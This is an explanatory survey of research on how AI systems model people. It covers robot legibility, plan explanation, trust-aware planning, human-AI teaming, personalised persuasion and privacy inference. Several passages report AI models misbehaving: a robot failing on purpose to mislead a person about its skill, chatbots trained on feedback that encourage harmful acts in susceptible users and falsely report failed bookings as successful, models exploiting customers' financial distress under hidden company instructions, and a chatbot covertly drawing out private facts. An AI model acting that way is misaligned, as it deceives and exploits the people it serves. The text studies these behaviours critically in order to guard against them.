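Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and each centimetre of movement adds a penalty of 0.2. The table compares a straight path with one that is 15 cm to the right when the hand is halfway to the cups.

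| Path | Total length | Chance the observer gives the right-hand cup at the halfway point | Predictability (straight path = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 41 cm | 71% | 1 |
| Swinging to the right | 46 cm | 91% | 0.42 |

The wider path makes the robot's goal clearer but its movement less predictable. An observer who already knew which cup was the goal would expect the robot to reach straight for it.

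In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderate exaggeration helped people recognise the goal, but too much confused them and made them less confident. According to the formula, swinging even further to the right would only make the goal clearer. People may have begun to consider explanations that the formula leaves out, such as a fault in the arm. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path can stray from what people expect.

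In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested legible and predictable robot motion in a task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that such motion improved performance, made the work more fluent and increased the trust people reported. This supports the claim that people trust a robot more if they can read its movements, though more trust is better only if the robot deserves it.

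### Explaining only what the person is missing

An AI's movements can show where it is going but not always why. An AI cook might carry soup the long way round because the short way is slippery. Someone who doesn't know this might think the AI is wasting time.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticised earlier systems for explaining plans only in terms of the system's own model, and called this a soliloquy. Such an explanation might prove that the long route is best by using criteria the person has never heard of. Model reconciliation instead starts from the difference between the AI's model of the task and what the person thinks that model is. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the AI's best plan the best plan in that model too.

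Suppose the short route takes four steps and the long one eight, but the risk of slipping makes the short route as bad as walking ten. The person doesn't know about the wet floor, a broken pot on the other side of the kitchen, or a new recipe for tomorrow. The AI can search these facts for the smallest set that would make the long route look best to the person. The wet floor is enough, because learning about it changes the short route in the person's model from four steps to the equivalent of ten. Mentioning the pot or the recipe would only give the person more to read.

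More than one small explanation may work. If the AI also needed to collect a dish on the long route, it could mention either the dish or the floor. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some explanations more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Someone about to walk across the kitchen would probably rather hear about the floor.

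This method depends on an accurate model of what the person believes. If the AI wrongly assumes that the person has seen the puddle, it may leave out the one fact they need. The AI's own model of the situation can also be wrong. If the floor is actually dry, a clear explanation will persuade the person to accept a bad plan.

An AI and its partner may need to correct each other's beliefs about intentions and capabilities over several tasks. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) presents a planner for doing this. In experiments, the planner improved team performance and increased people's trust in the robot.

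### Planning with trust as a hidden variable

A robot can't see how much a person trusts it, but it can estimate this from whether they step in. Chen and colleagues used a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's trust. Instead of remembering the whole history of the interaction, the robot summarises it as a single number, the person's trust θ. After each attempt,

new θ = *a* × old θ + *b* + random variation,

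where *a* and *b* depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted. A second model gives the probability that someone with a certain level of trust will step in when the robot reaches for a certain object.

Chen and colleagues learned both models from data on 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. The robot then planned its actions to maximise the team's total points, allowing for each action's effect on the person's trust.

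Chen and colleagues tested a robot that takes people's trust into account, with 201 people in simulation and 20 working with a real robot. In the first experiments, the robot could handle every object, but many people were afraid it would break the glass. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most. The trust-aware robot moved the three bottles first and took the glass later. For example, if the glass is worth 3 points, and a person lets the robot take it with probability 0.4 at the start and 0.8 after seeing it move the bottles, the robot gets an average of 1.2 points for the glass by taking it first and 2.4 by waiting. People stepped in significantly less often with the trust-aware robot.

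The plan changes if the robot often drops the glass. If it succeeds half the time, each attempt loses 3 points on average, so the person should step in. A robot designed to maximise trust would discourage the person from stepping in. The model instead led the robot to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that people would trust it less and take the glass themselves.

Under the reward function, the robot can raise its expected score by failing on purpose. It loses a point by failing with one bottle. If that lowers the chance that the person lets it try the glass from 0.9 to 0.4, it saves 1.5 points on average, for a net gain of half a point. But the robot would be misleading the person about its skill with bottles to correct their belief about its skill with the glass. Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that could would do better to warn the person that it might drop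 the glass.

A single number for trust also doesn't distinguish between tasks, or between trust in a robot's ability and trust in its intentions. Someone may trust a robot with plastic but not with glass, no matter how many bottles it has moved. Chen and colleagues assumed that people wouldn't expect the robot to deceive them, so their trust would depend mainly on how capable it seemed. That assumption could fail if people found out that a robot was failing on purpose.

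### Learning when to rely on an AI

People can learn how much to trust an AI if they find out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report that participants in most experiments on AI assistance never find this out. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review, on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. That review had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

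The typical study had one session of about 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the correct answers. Berger and colleagues compared these with the rest using Hedges' *g*, which is positive if the team beat the better of its two members. A value of 1 means a lead of one standard deviation. The ranges show where the true value lies with 95% probability.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
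|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Teamwork was clearly worse when people got explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

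The evidence that feedback helps is tentative, because both ranges for studies with feedback include zero and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies compared people who received feedback with similar people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. When Berger and colleagues accounted for such differences one at a time, the effects kept the same direction. In three studies with detailed data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI over time, but only if they had useful clues to its accuracy.

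A chatbot can easily give explanations, but it can't supply the feedback by itself. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers may be wrong, so people need to learn the truth from another source. A cook gets such feedback constantly by seeing whether the soup arrives on time, but someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice may never get it.

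### When the AI repeats what a person already knows

People can also misjudge an AI's advice because they don't realise that it rests on evidence they have already considered. Suppose someone has seen nine equally strong clues, five for answer A and four for answer B. An AI has seen only three of these clues, all for B, and recommends B. If the person mistakes those three for new clues, they count seven for B against five for A and switch to B, even though the AI has added no new evidence.

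This error is called correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues modelled a person who makes it as adding up

person's evidence + *w* × AI's evidence,

where *w* is the weight the person gives to the AI. Evidence is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Kong and colleagues proved that a weak AI can make such a person less accurate if

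λ > 1 − *w*/2.

With full weight (*w* = 1), this happens once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. With half weight, the overlap must exceed 75%. Trusting the AI less can therefore protect someone who doesn't notice the overlap, but they also gain less when the AI has new evidence.

In this model, the harm is often small. For example, a person with ten clues is right 76.0% of the time alone. An AI that has one of the same clues lowers this to 75.2%, and an AI that has three lowers it to 74.8%, so up to a point a better-informed AI does more harm. If the person gives the AI with three clues half weight, their accuracy is 75.6%.

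Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller model Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. They analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with help from an AI.

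| AI | AI alone | Person with AI | Estimated overlap (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 0.13 |

The main problem here was that people trusted the AI too little. They gave it only about 29% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. At that weight, the AI could harm even someone who ignored overlap completely only if the overlap reached about 86%, far more than in these data. The data also showed that people didn't ignore overlap completely, but not how much of it they noticed.

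In MIT's announcement, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The model shows how this could happen, but ChatBench contains no evidence that it did.

More trust would have helped people working with GPT-4o. When it disagreed with them, they took its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that selected whichever answer was more likely to be right took GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama-3.1-8b, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the person's confidence and how often the AI got each question right, while people could also read the AI's answer and spot bad reasoning. Telling everyone to trust AI more would therefore help with some systems but not others.

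Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, which could make the team more accurate even if the AI's own accuracy did not improve. An AI that models its partner's beliefs could tailor this help to each person by estimating which clues they have already seen and pointing out the others.

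## How can a model of a person harm them?

If an AI has a wrong model of a person, it may help with something the person doesn't want. A more accurate model makes this less likely and lets the AI help better, but may also help it work out how to get the person to act against their own interests.

### Acting on a guess or asking first

Mistaken help can be worse than none, because the person has to notice and undo it. In MindZero's household tests, the simulated person was slowed down when the helper worked towards random goals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues warn that mistakes about what people want could also reduce their autonomy.

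Suppose an AI cook thinks there is a 70% chance that a person wants tomato soup and a 30% chance that they want onion soup. If it starts the wrong soup, the person loses 20 seconds clearing it up. A question costs the person 4 seconds and settles the matter. Acting on the guess has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds, so the AI should ask. In general, it should ask if

(1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking,

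where *p* is the probability that its guess is right.

| Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting on a 70% guess | Cost of asking | Acting is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds | 60% |
| 20 seconds | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 80% |
| 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 seconds | 96% |

This only works if the 70% is accurate. If such guesses are right only half the time, acting loses 10 seconds on average in the original example. A question takes time and may also distract the person, as many people in the burger kitchen found with messages. Sometimes the AI can avoid the choice. For example, if both soups need a dish, it can fetch one while it waits to see which ingredients the person picks up.

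### Stereotypes

An AI that knows little about someone may rely on what is typical of people like them. Suppose 70% of an AI cook's older partners have been slow, so it gives every older person the easiest job. It misjudges the other 30%, and every AI that learned from similar partners will make the same mistake about a fast older cook. The AI may never discover its mistake, because someone with an easy job has little chance to show how fast they are.

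Chatbots form impressions of their users too. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for these impressions inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. They trained probes to read these four traits from the chatbot's internal numbers. The best probe for each trait was right at least 94% of the time on conversations held back from training.

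They also changed the chatbot's impression of the user. If *x* is a list of the chatbot's internal numbers and *v* is a direction associated with a trait, such as high socioeconomic status, they replaced *x* with

*x* + *Nv*,

where *N* sets the strength of the change. For each trait, they asked the chatbot 30 questions and pushed its impression in opposite directions. GPT-4 could tell which reply went with which kind of user for at least 93% of the questions. The chatbot's answers therefore depend on this information, which a probe that only reads it couldn't have shown.

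In one test, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the chatbot's guess about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

The probes may work less well on real people, because they were trained on language models' imitations of how different people talk. Chen, Wu and colleagues dropped a non-binary gender category partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) uses probes to study how stereotypes shape what a model infers about its user over a longer conversation. It cites earlier evidence that models don't disclose, when asked, that they tailor their answers in this way.

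### Learning whom to manipulate

The knowledge that lets an AI help someone can also let it steer them. In the block-moving game described earlier, Bob had to work out Alice's goal whether he wanted to help or hinder her. A chatbot that recognises when someone is lonely or easily led could use that knowledge to advise them more carefully or to take advantage of them.

An AI can learn to manipulate susceptible users without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave better ratings to sensible advice, but a few preferred encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the chatbot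 learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give good ratings to encouragement and the other 980 give them to sensible advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice earns 980 good ratings, and one that encourages everyone earns 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns all 1,000 by giving each group the response it prefers.

Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen conversations include none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish a chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users from the original. When Williams and colleagues had a similar chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

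They also tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not always. In a flight-booking task, the chatbot trained without this filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking.

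Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does so in real products. The simulation's realism matters less than it might seem, because the result requires only a small minority of users to reward bad advice.

### Working for someone else

A company can also tell a chatbot to steer its customers. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models respond to such instructions. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, recorded which option a model recommended, and then instructed it to promote the other one. In one case, a customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason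 to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Among the nine open-weight models, the share of replies that pushed this option rose from 14% to 54% after the instruction. To check whether the models were targeting vulnerable people, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it wasn't an issue. The instruction made the models more likely to use the customer's financial situation as a sales argument, and this increase was 10 percentage points larger when money was tight.

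This behaviour isn't inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but was less likely to use a customer's finances as an argument when money was tight.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the models said, not whether customers would have followed the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people consulted an AI adviser with a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. But Jiang and colleagues also note that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found no reliable link between how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it succeeds.

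### Does knowing someone make AI more persuasive?

The early evidence conflicted. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than general ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that tailoring gave no such advantage to political messages written by GPT-4.

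A well-known finding that personalisation makes GPT-4 more persuasive has weakened since it was published. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given six facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these facts than without them. An *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and that difference is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The study was too small to rule out either a large benefit from the facts or none.

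*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. In some conversations, the model had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. The table compares the effect of this information with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
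|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading its message | 2.94 |

Personalisation made models more persuasive, but by at most one point with any method. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so false information may be a greater danger in political persuasion than tailored messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

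Personalisation can backfire if the AI has the wrong idea of someone. In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the two studies.

An AI may not need to understand someone to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 argue for one of three policies by choosing which facts to reveal. o3 first tried to persuade a program that responded only to facts relevant to the program's preferences. When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. o3 was better than the human persuaders at persuading real people, but its lead was statistically significant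 only when the researchers had told it about its target.

These averages don't rule out serious harm to a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their study also based personalisation on people's opinions and backgrounds, not on signs that someone was distressed or easily led. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot identified the few users it could exploit.

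Most of these studies involved a single message or conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used answers from a survey, and a third had no information about the person beforehand. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but equally so with all three versions. Personalisation also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test at the end.

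The study also found weaker signs of influence. People who used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they revealed rose faster from day to day. They didn't report sharing more, so they may not have noticed. The analyses were exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the results need repeating.

### Inferring what people didn't say

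People can reveal private information without meaning to. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and relationship status. In one example, a person complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

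The best accuracy was about 85%, or 95% if the model could make three guesses. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers would. The researchers judged the correct answers themselves from each profile, so the test covered only traits that a careful human reader could infer. The models date from 2023, and today's much stronger ones can probably infer more, though they may also refuse more often.

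Combining several such traits can identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite evidence that location, gender and date of birth can single out half of the US population. They conclude that the traits they studied are personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines the term as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The definition alone doesn't determine when a company may infer these traits.

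A chatbot can also draw out the information it needs. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues gave one a hidden instruction to learn private facts while appearing to chat normally, and it did so by asking questions that seemed harmless. Website visitors have little protection against this because they can't see a chatbot's instructions. According to Jiang and colleagues, more than 10,000 websites already use third-party chatbots.

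### What might protect people

One proposal is to show people the AI's model of them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation. The 19 people who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control. Sixteen were students or researchers, so the public might react differently. The dashboard also requires access to the chatbot's internal numbers, which companies often keep private. It wouldn't reveal a hidden sales goal.

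Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to do little to reduce manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that labels on AI-generated content haven't proven effective at reducing it, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive.

The dashboard also lets people correct the chatbot by setting a trait to what they want it to assume. As the flight example shows, this can change the answers a great deal. But correcting one trait doesn't delete the rest of its model of them, and the chatbot can still read everything they wrote.

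None of these studies directly tested deletion, but Akbulut and colleagues' third chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next, and people found it just as competent as the personalised versions. Users who want general advice might therefore lose little by deleting an assistant's memory. They would lose more in a long project, where they would have to repeat their instructions, and deletion wouldn't stop the assistant from making new inferences in the next conversation.

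Limiting what an AI can infer is difficult. Staab and colleagues ran people's comments through tools that remove personal information, but language models could still infer many traits from local phrases and other clues. Most of the models also answered requests for private information about the writers instead of refusing.

Regulators or websites could instead look for misuse. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect whether a sales pitch exploited something the customer had disclosed. The best program was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply, while general-purpose language models were right at most 62% of the time. But when the company had told the chatbot to hide its goal, programs trained only on open sales pitches did little better than chance at detecting whether the company was behind the pitch. Training on several styles of hidden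 instruction helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals, which would make such detection unnecessary.

Asking before acting addresses a different problem, mistaken help. In assistance games, an AI has a reason to resolve its uncertainty first, but we can learn little from the trials described here about when a question works better than a guess. In MindZero's trial with 12 students, for example, every helper acted on its guesses. A model also has to know what to ask, and o3 apparently didn't when it had to discover its target's preferences.

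An AI's questions also carry a risk, because the answers improve its model of the person. Telling an AI cook which soup you want reveals very little, but a company's chatbot that is instructed to sell you a loan can use what you tell it about your debts.
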